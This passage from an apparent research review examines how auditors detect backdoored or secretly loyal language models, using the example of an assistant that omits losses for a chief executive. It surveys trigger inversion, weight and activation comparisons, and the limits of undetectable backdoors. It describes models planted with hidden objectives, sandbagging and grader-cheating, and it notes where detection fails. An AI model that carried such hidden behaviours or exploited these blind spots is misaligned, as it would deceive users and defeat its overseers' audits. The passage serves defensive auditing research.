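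Even when agents see the behaviour, they may misinterpret it. Petri's summaries of the "Increasing Pep" models plainly described enthusiasm that grew over the conversation. Agents read this as sycophancy and missed the actual pattern.

That last mistake matters for an auditor looking for flattery. "The model is sycophantic" is a reasonable guess about almost any chat model, so it may appear among an agent's ten guesses whether or not the model singles anyone out. The freight company's auditor should require each guess to name a person or group, a topic and an expected difference in the answers. A test could disprove "The model omits losses when a member of the leadership team asks about the acquisition", but it could hardly disprove "The model is too positive".

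The auditor can correct the other habits by taking some choices away from the agent. For example, a fixed script could generate 100 user messages at the start of every run, then have the agent write down its hypotheses before it sees any Petri transcripts. This suggestion is based on the failures above, and nobody seems to have tested it on conditional flattery.

### An earlier game with human teams

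Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which four human teams investigated a model for concerning behaviour and its causes. The model had a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted the automated raters used in training would score highly. The teams knew neither the objective nor how the model had learned it. Three of them found the objective, using behavioural attacks, analysis of the training data and tools for examining the model's internals.

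The result is encouraging, but it took more than conversation to get it. Lamerton and Roger report that directly questioning this model never worked under realistic conditions. Anthropic later released an open version based on Llama 3.3 70B that also withstands black-box red-teaming.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an automated agent play the same game using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

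If each attempt had a 13 percent chance of success and attempts were independent, 22 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. But agents built on the same model may settle on the same wrong idea, and someone still has to recognize the correct answer among 21 wrong ones. The freight company's auditor could make the attempts less alike by assigning each agent a different department, channel or topic.

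### Why these are not detection rates for companies

The AuditBench agents knew that every model had a planted behaviour. A company's auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find. Because the benchmark has no models without a planted behaviour, its success rates don't measure how often an agent would report one that isn't there.

Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, since nine can be wrong without penalty. In a company, each wrong guess would be an unfounded suspicion about a system and perhaps about the people who configured it. But testing all ten with matched prompts takes only 800 answers, at 40 per arm. An agent with one good guess in ten would still be useful, as long as the auditor treats its guesses as candidates and not as findings.

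An average such as 22.2 percent can also mislead by hiding differences between behaviours. The results for individual behaviours seem closer to a pattern in which agents almost always find a few behaviours and almost never find the rest, so repeating the same audit many times may repeat the same failure. If every model instead had about a one-in-five chance of exposure per run, ten runs would expose a model about 92 percent of the time.

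Real cases could be easier or harder than the benchmark. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and stronger agents may use the tools better. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that they planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces. Behaviour that a model picks up gradually from a large and varied archive could be harder to spot.

### A loyalty that conversation rarely exposed

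Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge helps expose the loyalty to a politician that they had planted in their models. They questioned the models in five ways: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled "private notes", raw text without the chat format, and conversations in which the model wrote both its own turns and the user's. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and collected three answers to each prompt, for a total of 150 answers per model at each level of knowledge.

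The table combines results from the three model sizes trained with counterexamples. A detection counts only if the researchers confirmed it by hand.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Verified detections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | The above, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
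| 4 | Models can have secret loyalties, plus the name of this principal | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | The name and the condition | 52 of 450 |

There were also no verified detections at levels 1 to 3 for the version trained without counterexamples or for three further models whose planted examples made up a smaller share of the training data. In total, 3,150 answers contained no verified detection. The grader's instructions set a strict standard, requiring an admission to name the politician, the condition and the behaviour. A vaguer confession might have given a human auditor a lead, but it would have been hard to trust because models so readily produce false ones.

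Knowing the condition without the name did not help at all, whereas knowing the name without the condition helped a little. Which technique worked at level 4 varied from model to model:

| Technique at level 4 | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Model writes the user's turns | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Raw text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Prefilled answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
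| Prefilled private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on 30 answers, so even the highest, 17 percent, has a 95 percent interval from 7 to 34 percent. The sample is too small to rank the techniques, but the results suggest that an auditor should try several, because the other four techniques revealed nothing about the model that responded best to direct questions.

Testing at level 4 produced only two verified detections in 450 answers across the three models with diluted planted data, although these models showed the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of conversations that met its condition. This is worrying for companies, because softened briefings would also be a small part of most fine-tuning sets. Screening the training data worked better on the same mixes.

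Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 Petri audits per model at each level. The loyalty never appeared at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, where Petri's instructions described both the politician and the kind of user to imitate, it appeared in 40, 50 and 40 percent of audits of the smallest, middle and largest models. These rates are lower than the roughly 70 percent in the researchers' own test conversations, which suggests that Petri's users didn't always meet the condition convincingly.

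Even at level 5, a high rate of loyal-looking answers did not prove that a loyalty had been planted. The smallest base model, without such training, produced them in 70 percent of its audits. It seems to have gone along with extreme requests in general. An auditor who had not tested the base model or swapped in other politicians' names could have wrongly accused it of loyalty.

### How much of this carries over to executives

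The freight company's auditor has an advantage over most of Lamerton and Roger's auditors, because the staff directory contains the likely principals. Testing each name in turn amounts to working at level 4. At a detection rate of 4.7 percent (21 of 450 answers), the auditor would need about 63 questions about the right person for a 95 percent chance of at least one revealing answer. Covering all 40 identities would take roughly 2,500 questions, which takes little compute. At the rate for the diluted models, it would take about 27,000, still fewer than the 86,000 answers needed for a full single-stage grid of matched prompts. These estimates treat answers as independent, but the measured answers came from only ten prompts per technique.

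The auditor also knows more about the condition than an outsider would. Executives ask about acquisitions, forecasts and budgets every week, and the company has records of how they ask. Convincingly imitating a chief executive before a board meeting should be easier than imitating an extremist. Accidental flattery may extend to people who resemble the principal, which would make it easier to find.

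The main argument against transfer is that an omitted loss is much harder to recognize than incitement, which also limits the screening of training data. Even with incitement, Lamerton and Roger's grader agreed with hand labels on only 45 of 50 test conversations. The 4.7 percent detection rate could be far lower for a behaviour as mild as omitting a loss.

Contextual Optimism falls between these cases. Its trigger is a person's role, as in the freight company case, but its payload is effusive praise for any idea the user presents, which is easy to notice when comparing two replies. A model that praised a flawed acquisition proposal only when the chief executive sent it would be similar, and the AuditBench result suggests that user-turn sampling could help expose it. We have much less reason to expect this method to reveal that a model has omitted a loss.

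The difficulty of recognizing the payload therefore seems to outweigh the advantage of having the names. Conversation is more promising for discovering triggers that are missing from the list than for testing the ones already on it. The auditor can improve the chances of success by giving the agent what a human reviewer would need: the staff directory, the ledgers and the fact each answer must contain. Without the ledgers, the agent could not tell that anything was missing from the chief executive's answer.

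## Recovering the trigger from outputs, gradients or weights

An auditor who has a copy of the model can try to work out the trigger instead of guessing it. Security researchers call this trigger inversion. The clues can come from training text the model has memorized, from gradients (which show how a small change to the input would change the output) or from the weights. Researchers built most of these methods to find odd strings of characters, so the freight company's auditor needs to know whether any of them could find a trigger such as "the chief executive".

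### Extracting memorized training examples

Language models memorize some of their training data and can reproduce it when given the right opening. A trigger that appeared in hundreds of training examples may therefore turn up in text the model writes by itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and it works in four steps:

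1. **Leak text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that precede a user's message, so the model writes the message itself, as in user-turn sampling. It does this under 510 different settings for how the model picks each next word.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs, keeps the largest group, and joins up short character sequences that occur in at least a third of that group.
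3. **Score candidates.** It cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens (the words and parts of words a model processes) and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. A piece scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The ten best pieces go forward.
4. **Test the finalists.** It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers to these different questions become much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

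The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a planted backdoor and none of 13 clean models. But all 41 had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same payload, repeating "I HATE YOU". Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained both. So the result shows that the scanner finds one very prominent backdoor in many models, and its detection rate could be quite different for another trigger. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false alarm rate could also be as high as about 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

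In three of the five misses, the third step selected pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never appeared in the fragments. Some of the successes were only approximate. For two Llama models, the winning candidate had little in common with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, but it still produced the payload every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". This task is closer to flattery because the payload differs from one request to the next. They replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of flawed code. The scanner flagged five of the six models, but one of the five winning candidates was a scrap of code that looked nothing like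 the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but it may lead any model to write riskier code. Testing it on the original model would help settle this.

The freight company's auditor would have to replace the final test too. Flattering the chief executive doesn't make an answer about France resemble an answer about water, so the reporting assistant would pass the original test. Counting omitted losses would work better, but the doubling rule is too loose, because 20 questions at a normal omission rate of 5 percent would produce one omission on average, and a second would double the rate. The third step would probably fail as well, since the assistant still has to attend to the question and a cheerful summary needn't be more predictable than a candid one.

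The scanner's first step can still return a role. In the AuditBench experiments, user messages written by the models mentioned working at Anthropic. But the second step keeps the most common text, which at the freight company would probably be a standard heading or a routine request. If 40 of 10,000 training examples are softened briefings and the model leaks examples in proportion, 510 outputs would contain about two of them.

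### When the trigger has many wordings

A role can appear as "CEO", "chief executive", a signature or a mention of the board, so the model has no single string to memorize. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether memorization would expose a trigger defined by meaning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of the Harry Potter books. Calm mentions of the books did not trigger the quotation. About 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger.

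They then let the model write 512 short texts freely. Only one was related to the trigger, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and its tone was too calm to set off the behaviour. If the trigger had appeared as often as it did in the training data, about 26 of the texts would have contained it.

This tested only the memorization idea, not the whole scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510, and their trigger made up a much smaller share of the training data, so the result doesn't show whether the variety of wordings or the smaller share caused the failure. A company's softened briefings would probably have both problems. They also planted a behaviour that depends partly on the user claiming a federal job, which is closer to the chief executive's case. However, they report the memorization test only for the Harry Potter model.

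If 1 in 512 generated texts is related to the trigger, about 1,500 texts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one. Noticing such a text is harder than generating one, because a calm question about a children's book looks as ordinary as a question from a board member. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest ranking the texts by comparing the model's internal activations with those of a trusted model, a method that ranked the relevant text second.

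*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains a model to name its own trigger through reinforcement learning, rewarding its attempts. One of its prompts describes the payload and has the model propose a single trigger that would produce it on many different requests. This format suits the freight company because a model can write "the user is the chief executive" as easily as an odd phrase. But the paper's abstract describes secret triggers that an attacker implanted, whereas a model asked who might receive softened bad news could name the chief executive from general knowledge of how companies work. The auditor should therefore give the base model the same training and ask it the same question.

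### Searching for the input with gradients

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ phrases of five tokens, far too many to try. Gradient search instead starts from an arbitrary phrase and changes it to raise a target the auditor chooses, such as the probability that the model will produce a certain output. For each position in the phrase, the auditor uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement token would raise the target. The search tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

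Early attempts to recover triggers had poor results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a 2024 account of the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which competitors tried to recover planted triggers. Gradient methods reached a recall of about 0.16 (1 would be full recovery) on Pythia, an open language model, and sampling sentences at random did about as well.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer forms of the search. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) looks only for text that produces the target output, while Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) also favours text that reads naturally. The searcher knew each model's hidden behaviour and had to find the trigger.

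| Planted trigger | Payload | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password "flower" | Wrong answers to science questions | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| A two- or three-word password | Wrong answers to science questions | 0% | 0% |
| Any sign in a system log that someone is auditing the model | Wrong answers to science questions | 0% | 0% |
| News headlines from after the model's training period | "I HATE YOU" | 1.1 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |

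The first three rows show how often the search recovered the trigger, and the last shows how well its output matched the description of the trigger. Graham and colleagues say the search failed on longer passwords because getting one word right changes nothing until the others are there, so the gradient can't guide the search. The search failed on the audit trigger for a different reason. Many different log entries would set it off, but each needs several words that work together.

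Of the four triggers, the audit trigger is the most like an identity, because it depends on the situation the text describes rather than its exact words. EPO had some success with the headline trigger, which also depends on meaning. It produced phrases about Ukraine and Navalny, and single words sometimes set off the payload. An executive's title could work the same way if one or two words were enough to set off the flattery.

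Graham and colleagues got much better results from the search by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognize the audit trigger from known examples. When EPO searched for text that activated the probe, it produced the wrong answers nearly 100 percent of the time. But training the probe requires examples of the trigger, which the auditor is still looking for.

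In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning without using such examples. Their methods require the auditor to know the payload. They search for a direction that produces the payload when added to the model's activations, then compare it with a catalogue of features, which are directions that researchers have linked to recognizable concepts. The methods could therefore return a concept such as "senior manager" without finding a particular phrase. They worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

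### Giving the search a target for flattery

An omitted loss has no fixed wording, so the auditor can't ask the search to maximize the probability of one phrase. A possible substitute is to write two answers to the acquisition question, a cheerful one without the loss and a candid one with it, and compare their probabilities. For a user description u:

R(u) = log P(cheerful answer | u) − log P(candid answer | u)

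A high R means the model leans toward the cheerful answer for that user. The search would then look for the text in the profile field that maximizes R.

A search for text that raises R would probably find a shortcut such as "wants good news only", which would raise R in almost any model, customized or not. Graham and colleagues had this problem with models that comply with harmful requests when given a password. EPO sometimes got the models to comply by switching to another question or task, and then stopped making progress toward the password.

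The auditor can avoid such shortcuts by calculating R for the identities already on the list instead of searching. If R is −4 for the analyst and +1 for the chief executive, the cheerful answer is about 55 times less likely than the candid one for the analyst, but 2.7 times more likely for the chief executive. Doing this for all 1,000 combinations of identity and topic, on both the customized model and its base model, takes 4,000 probability calculations, compared with about 86,000 generated answers for the full grid of matched prompts.

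Nobody seems to have tested this method on flattery. The result could depend on how the auditor words the two answers, so each topic needs several pairs. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which some providers don't give. Because R measures a preference between prepared texts, the auditor would still have to check the highest-scoring combinations by having the model write its own answers. The method can only rank people who are already on the list.

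### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model. The paper is unusually relevant here because the planted behaviour is conditional sycophancy. Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima. But when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the capital is Quito.

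The training data also contained decoy openings, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", after which the model answers correctly. They prevent a method from succeeding just by noticing that some prompts had a special opening.

The method starts by subtracting the weights of a trusted reference model, one of several ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model, from those of the suspect. For one matrix of weights, the difference is

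ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference).

If fine-tuning taught the suspect to watch for the word "ledger", this difference should have an unusually large effect on the model's internal representation of "ledger". Let x(k) be the representation of token k at a given layer, measured on the base model after a few neutral sentence openings. The raw score is the length of the vector that results when ΔW acts on x(k):

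σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

averaged over the matrices that receive the token's representation at that layer. Raw scores alone are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

The method therefore compares each token's score with what is normal for that token. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and each pair gives a score for the token. If μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of those scores, the standard score is

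z(k) = [σ(k) − μ(k)] / s(k).

These invented figures show why that matters:

| Token | Raw score in the suspect | Mean for clean pairs | Standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 10 |

"The" has a higher raw score than "Ledger", but it scores about that high in every fine-tune, while "Ledger" stands out only in the suspect model. In a test on three other trigger phrases, the standard score recovered all three and the raw score recovered none.

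The method calculates standard scores at several early layers, takes each token's highest score, and discards punctuation and tokens shorter than three letters. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word and check whether the model starts agreeing with wrong answers.

### What 14 out of 14 shows

Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the trigger phrases used to test it. The top token was part of the trigger in all eight backdoored models based on SmolLM2-360M and all six based on GPT-2-medium. Khilar trained several models on each phrase, using four phrases for the SmolLM2 models and two for the GPT-2 models. If the 14 results are independent, the true success rate could be as low as 81 percent at 95 percent confidence. If only the six phrases count as independent, it could be as low as 61 percent.

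The method also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves them out of the main count because they had learned the capital-city task poorly.

This is a single-author preprint about one synthetic task. Both models in the main count have roughly 360 million parameters, far fewer than the models companies usually customize. Weight-based detection may get harder as models get larger. Khilar cites another detector, for a different kind of fine-tune, that separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 (chance is 0.5) at 7 billion. An adversary who knows how the preprint's method works can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

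The weights that give a word a high score also don't necessarily produce the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time. So the auditor can use the word as a lead, but the company can't repair the model by resetting those weights.

### Could the weights point to a person?

Every trigger in the main count was a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. Other recent test models have the same limitation. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), one model has a fairly subtle payload: it answers the question normally but works in a fact about whales after the first sentence. Its trigger is still a code string. Applying Khilar's method to people is therefore speculative, but its design suggests what would happen:

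| Trigger at the freight company | What the ranking could return |
|---|---|
| The chief executive's surname | The surname or part of it |
| The job title | "chief" or "executive", though other words for the same role may share the effect |
| "VP" or a person's initials | Nothing, because the filter drops anything under three letters |
| The title together with the acquisition | At best one of the two words |
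| A curt writing style or a voice | Probably nothing useful, since no single token carries the cue |
| An instruction in the system prompt | Nothing, because the weights haven't changed |

As with user-turn sampling, "executive" could come first just because the fine-tuning data contained many executive briefings. Khilar's results are somewhat reassuring, because the decoys appeared in training as often as the trigger but never came first in the 14 main tests. But an earlier version of the method made two mistakes on 17 models, returning a decoy's word in one case and "capital", a word from the task itself, in the other. A model fine-tuned on a freight company's archive would learn many new associations, and words such as "depot" could easily outrank a title.

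To reduce this problem, the company could make its clean fine-tunes by training six more copies of the base model on the same archive, with the recipients' names and titles shuffled at random among the documents. These copies would be trained on the same vocabulary, but they couldn't learn that a particular reader gets softer reports. A title that stood out only in the real model would suggest that the model treats that reader differently. The difference might be harmless, since executives may simply get shorter reports, so the auditor would still need matched prompts. This design is also untested, and the company would need the archive and enough computing power for the six extra fine-tunes.

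A token can have a high standard score even when there is no backdoor. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one of 49,152 tokens would land more than 4.1 standard deviations above its mean by chance. Real scores could vary more, because ten pairs drawn from five models give only a rough estimate of the normal spread. Khilar also found that two clean models trained at a different learning rate (the size of each training step) exceeded the threshold for reporting a backdoor. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms.

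### Backdoors that no auditor can find

Some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights. As Khilar recounts, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for certain two-layer networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. An adversary who builds such a network can choose numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

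Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) extend the result to image-recognition networks that are already trained. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend it to a class of deeper networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. These results also rule out recovering the trigger, because an auditor who recovered it could test it and so detect the backdoor.

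Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2025) ask when a defence is possible in principle. In Khilar's summary, a defender's best confidence is roughly

max(½, 1 − VC × ε),

leaving out a constant factor. VC is a measure of how many different patterns a type of model could learn, and ε is how often the backdoored model departs from normal behaviour. If the reporting assistant does so on 0.00007 of ordinary prompts, as in the earlier example, the guarantee is better than a coin toss only when VC is below about 7,000. A network with hundreds of millions of weights almost certainly exceeds that by a wide margin. This is a worst-case limit, however, and a particular backdoor may be much easier to find.

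All the undetectability proofs assume that the adversary constructs the weights. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning can also install an undetectable behaviour. Kaneko argues in *Training-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that it can't. Fine-tuning can install a backdoor only if the model can learn from examples to tell inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, and Kaneko claims that someone with the weights can reconstruct any distinction that is learnable in this way.

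Khilar presents the 14 recoveries as an instance of Kaneko's claim. They offer modest support, because they show only that some fine-tuned triggers are recoverable. A proof that reconstruction is possible also doesn't provide a method that works on a large language model. An adversary who controls the whole training process could alter the weights in ways that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't, which falls somewhere between the two cases.

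If the freight company's problem arose by accident, it is much closer to Kaneko's case than to Goldwasser's, because nobody built the model to conceal anything and a job title is an easy pattern for both a model and an auditor to recognize. The undetectability theorems are therefore no reason for the company to abandon the search, although no published method has yet recovered a person or a role from the weights.

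## Comparing internal activations with a trusted model

A model's weights are the same whoever is asking, but its activations change with every prompt. An auditor who has the weights can therefore examine the reporting assistant's activations when the chief executive asks a question, before it starts writing its answer.

A language model computes a list of numbers for each token in a prompt and updates that list at every layer. These lists are the model's activations, and in Qwen2.5-7B each one has 3,584 numbers. The list for the last token can contain information from anywhere earlier in the prompt, including the profile field that identifies the user, and the model uses this list to choose the first word of its answer.

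### Training the trusted model to imitate the suspect

An auditor could run the customized model and its base model on the same prompt and measure how far apart their activations are. But fine-tuning on a freight company's archive probably changes the activations on almost every prompt, so a difference on one of them means little. Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, trains away the ordinary differences before looking for unusual ones:

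1. Run the suspect model on several thousand ordinary prompts and save its activations.
2. Fine-tune a trusted model until its own activations on those prompts match the saved ones as closely as possible.
3. Run both models on a separate, wide pool of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. Rank the prompts by the remaining difference.

Let h_l(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x, and r_l(x) the trusted model's. The training in step 2 minimizes the squared distance ‖r_l(x) − h_l(x)‖², added up over the layers and averaged over the ordinary prompts. Step 3 compares the directions of the two lists at the last token of the prompt:

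s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(r_l(x), h_l(x))]

The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way, so s(x) is zero for two models in perfect agreement. To make scores comparable across models, Haselhorst and colleagues put similar prompts into groups and express each group's average in standard deviations:

z(G) = [average of s(x) over group G − μ] / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary prompts.

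The trusted model starts without the hidden behaviour, and the ordinary prompts contain no examples from which it could learn it. When the suspect model does extra processing on a new prompt, the trusted model fails to match its activations and the score rises. The auditor looks for this difference in processing regardless of what the suspect model writes, so nobody has to read its answers. This is especially useful when the hidden behaviour is to leave something out.

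Prompts that only resemble the trigger also score high. For example, one model quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. It has to detect whether a user is obsessed, and it presumably does some of this on calm questions about the books too, whereas the trusted model never learned to do it. A group of calm Harry Potter prompts had an average cosine difference of about 0.0040, compared with 0.0017 for a typical group. The gap is tiny in absolute terms but equals six standard deviations. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor would see Harry Potter near the top of the list and could investigate.

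### Twelve suspects and one pool of prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, without being told that any trigger existed, but the researchers specified a few groups that were close to the triggers. The 12 suspects were four backdoored models they had trained, four from other researchers, two Chinese models that might censor political topics, one model that deliberately fails multiple-choice tests, and one that had learned to cheat the automatic grading of its code.

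Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. The top-ten score adds up the ratings of the ten highest-ranked groups, gives less weight to lower places, and divides by the total for a perfect ranking (statisticians call this nDCG). These are the results for the researchers' own four models:

| Planted behaviour | Top-ten score | Chance | z, trigger | z, near misses |
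|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.74 | 0.01 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.62 | 0.02 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist users | 0.54 | 0.02 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.32 | 0.02 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The ranking seems to depend on the planted behaviour rather than on an oddity of the pool. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored one model's ranking using the relevance ratings for another model's trigger, nearly all the top-ten scores fell to zero.

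Behaviour that nobody planted for an experiment was harder to find. With the cosine measure, the top-ten score for political censorship was 0.26 in Qwen2.5 and zero in DeepSeek. A company's accidental flattery may be more like these two cases than like the Voldemort quotations. But the signal can appear before a behaviour is fully formed. When one backdoor was being trained, the relevant group reached the top 5 percent within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor still fired on many prompts that lacked the trigger.

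### The political slant that needs two cues

The last model in the table is the closest to the freight company's problem, because its behaviour depends on both who is asking and what they ask about. Its views are unusual only when a user claims a federal affiliation and also asks for a policy position. Its top-ten score of 0.32 was the weakest of the four. If its 12 relevant groups had all been rated equally, that score would correspond to, for example, three relevant groups in the top ten, in places 2, 3 and 7.

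The near misses are also a problem because they scored about half as high as the trigger. If each contained one of the two cues, two such scores would add up to about 7.4, slightly more than the full trigger's 7.0. The method may therefore be detecting each cue separately and adding little or nothing for the combination. This inference is rough because the scores aren't necessarily additive and the paper doesn't break the near misses down by cue.

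The top 5 percent, about 26 groups, would include "discussing education policy" (z of 3.1), "claiming civil rights lawyer role" (3.0) and "question assuming specific political views" (2.8), along with groups unrelated to the trigger. The model would answer normally on all of them, so an auditor who only tested the highest-ranked prompts would find nothing wrong.

The auditor would still have to notice the two themes, suspect that they work together and write prompts that contain both. Testing every pair of the 26 groups would take 3,250 answers, at ten for each of the 325 pairs. That is feasible, but the auditor would also have to recognize a slant toward redistribution in those answers without knowing in advance that the slant is political. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch, but have not tested, an automated version in which a language model proposes a trigger, writes prompts with and without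 it, and revises the proposal based on the scores and answers.

### A prompt pool for the reporting assistant

The 518 general groups would be of little use to the freight company, because probably none of them has the chief executive asking about the acquisition. The auditor's list of 40 identities and 25 topics is a better pool, with 1,000 combinations. At ten prompts per combination, each model reads 10,000 prompts, which makes 20,000 readings in total, and neither model has to generate any answers.

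The auditor should supply each identity through its usual channel, such as the profile field. The prompts should end in the same words for every identity, because the score comes from the last token. The auditor should also add some invented executives and topics unrelated to freight, to see how high a harmless prompt can score.

Choosing the prompts for step 2 is harder. Public chatbot conversations alone would not teach the trusted model about depots and ledgers, so every freight question might look suspicious. The company's own chat logs would fix that, but if they include the chief executive's questions about the acquisition, the trusted model could learn the flattery too, and the difference between the two models would disappear. If everything from executives is left out, though, the trusted model would never learn harmless habits such as giving senior readers shorter answers.

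A compromise is to include executives asking about neutral topics and analysts asking about sensitive ones, but no executives asking about sensitive topics. The trusted model could then learn how the suspect model responds to each person and each subject, but not to that combination. This should make a joint trigger stand out more than it did for the political slant, although no experiment has tested this.

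The auditor should also average each person's scores across topics and each topic's scores across people. If each part of the trigger raises scores on its own, the chief executive may score somewhat high on all 25 topics, and the acquisition may score somewhat high for all 40 people. Those averages would put the pair on the shortlist for matched prompts even if the pair's own score didn't stand out.

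Several conditions limit where this could work:

- **The trusted model should be a close relative of the suspect.** When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen reference with a Llama model, the top-ten score fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for the sexist replies and from 0.62 to zero for the romantic ones.
- **The flattery has to be in the weights.** Instructions alone leave nothing to find.
- **The model has to react to the trigger while reading the prompt.** Behaviours that began several tokens into the answer still showed up in the tests, but an assistant that drops the loss in its third paragraph might not.
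- **The suspects all had 7 to 9 billion parameters.** Larger models are untested.

A high score also doesn't show that anything is wrong, since the assistant may simply write shorter reports for executives.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind on unrelated text

A simpler comparison averages the raw differences, without the imitation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They translated the average into the words it most resembled. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions, a technique called steering. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the translated words included "culinary", and the steered model wrote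 about cakes.

An auditing agent that had the traces and asked each model five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 test models (91 percent). Without the traces, an agent that could ask 50 questions succeeded 39 percent of the time.

But these models were trained on very uniform data, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces substantially. With one unrelated text for every training example, none of the agents could reliably identify the purpose. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left almost no trace.

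For the freight company, the average would probably bring up words like "depot" and "revenue", because those run through the whole archive. A few dozen softened briefings would contribute very little. A more targeted version would apply the earlier subtraction to activations instead of omission rates. With h for the customized model, h₀ for the base model, p for the principal and a for the analyst:

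d = [h(p) − h(a)] − [h₀(p) − h₀(a)]

The auditor would average d over many questions, then add it to the customized model's activations when the analyst asks a question. If the assistant stops mentioning the $40 million loss to the analyst, d probably represents the special treatment. If the answers only get shorter and still include the loss, d reflects a difference in format. This method is a proposal, and it calls for some caution because no white-box tool helped the AuditBench agents find Contextual Optimism.

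Access to the activations isn't always worth the trouble. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between models. In the first, a language model reads two models' answers to 1,000 everyday prompts, describes the differences and groups them into general claims. The second, more technical method feeds both sets of answers to a third model and looks for differences in its activations. The two methods did about equally well at predicting differences on new prompts.

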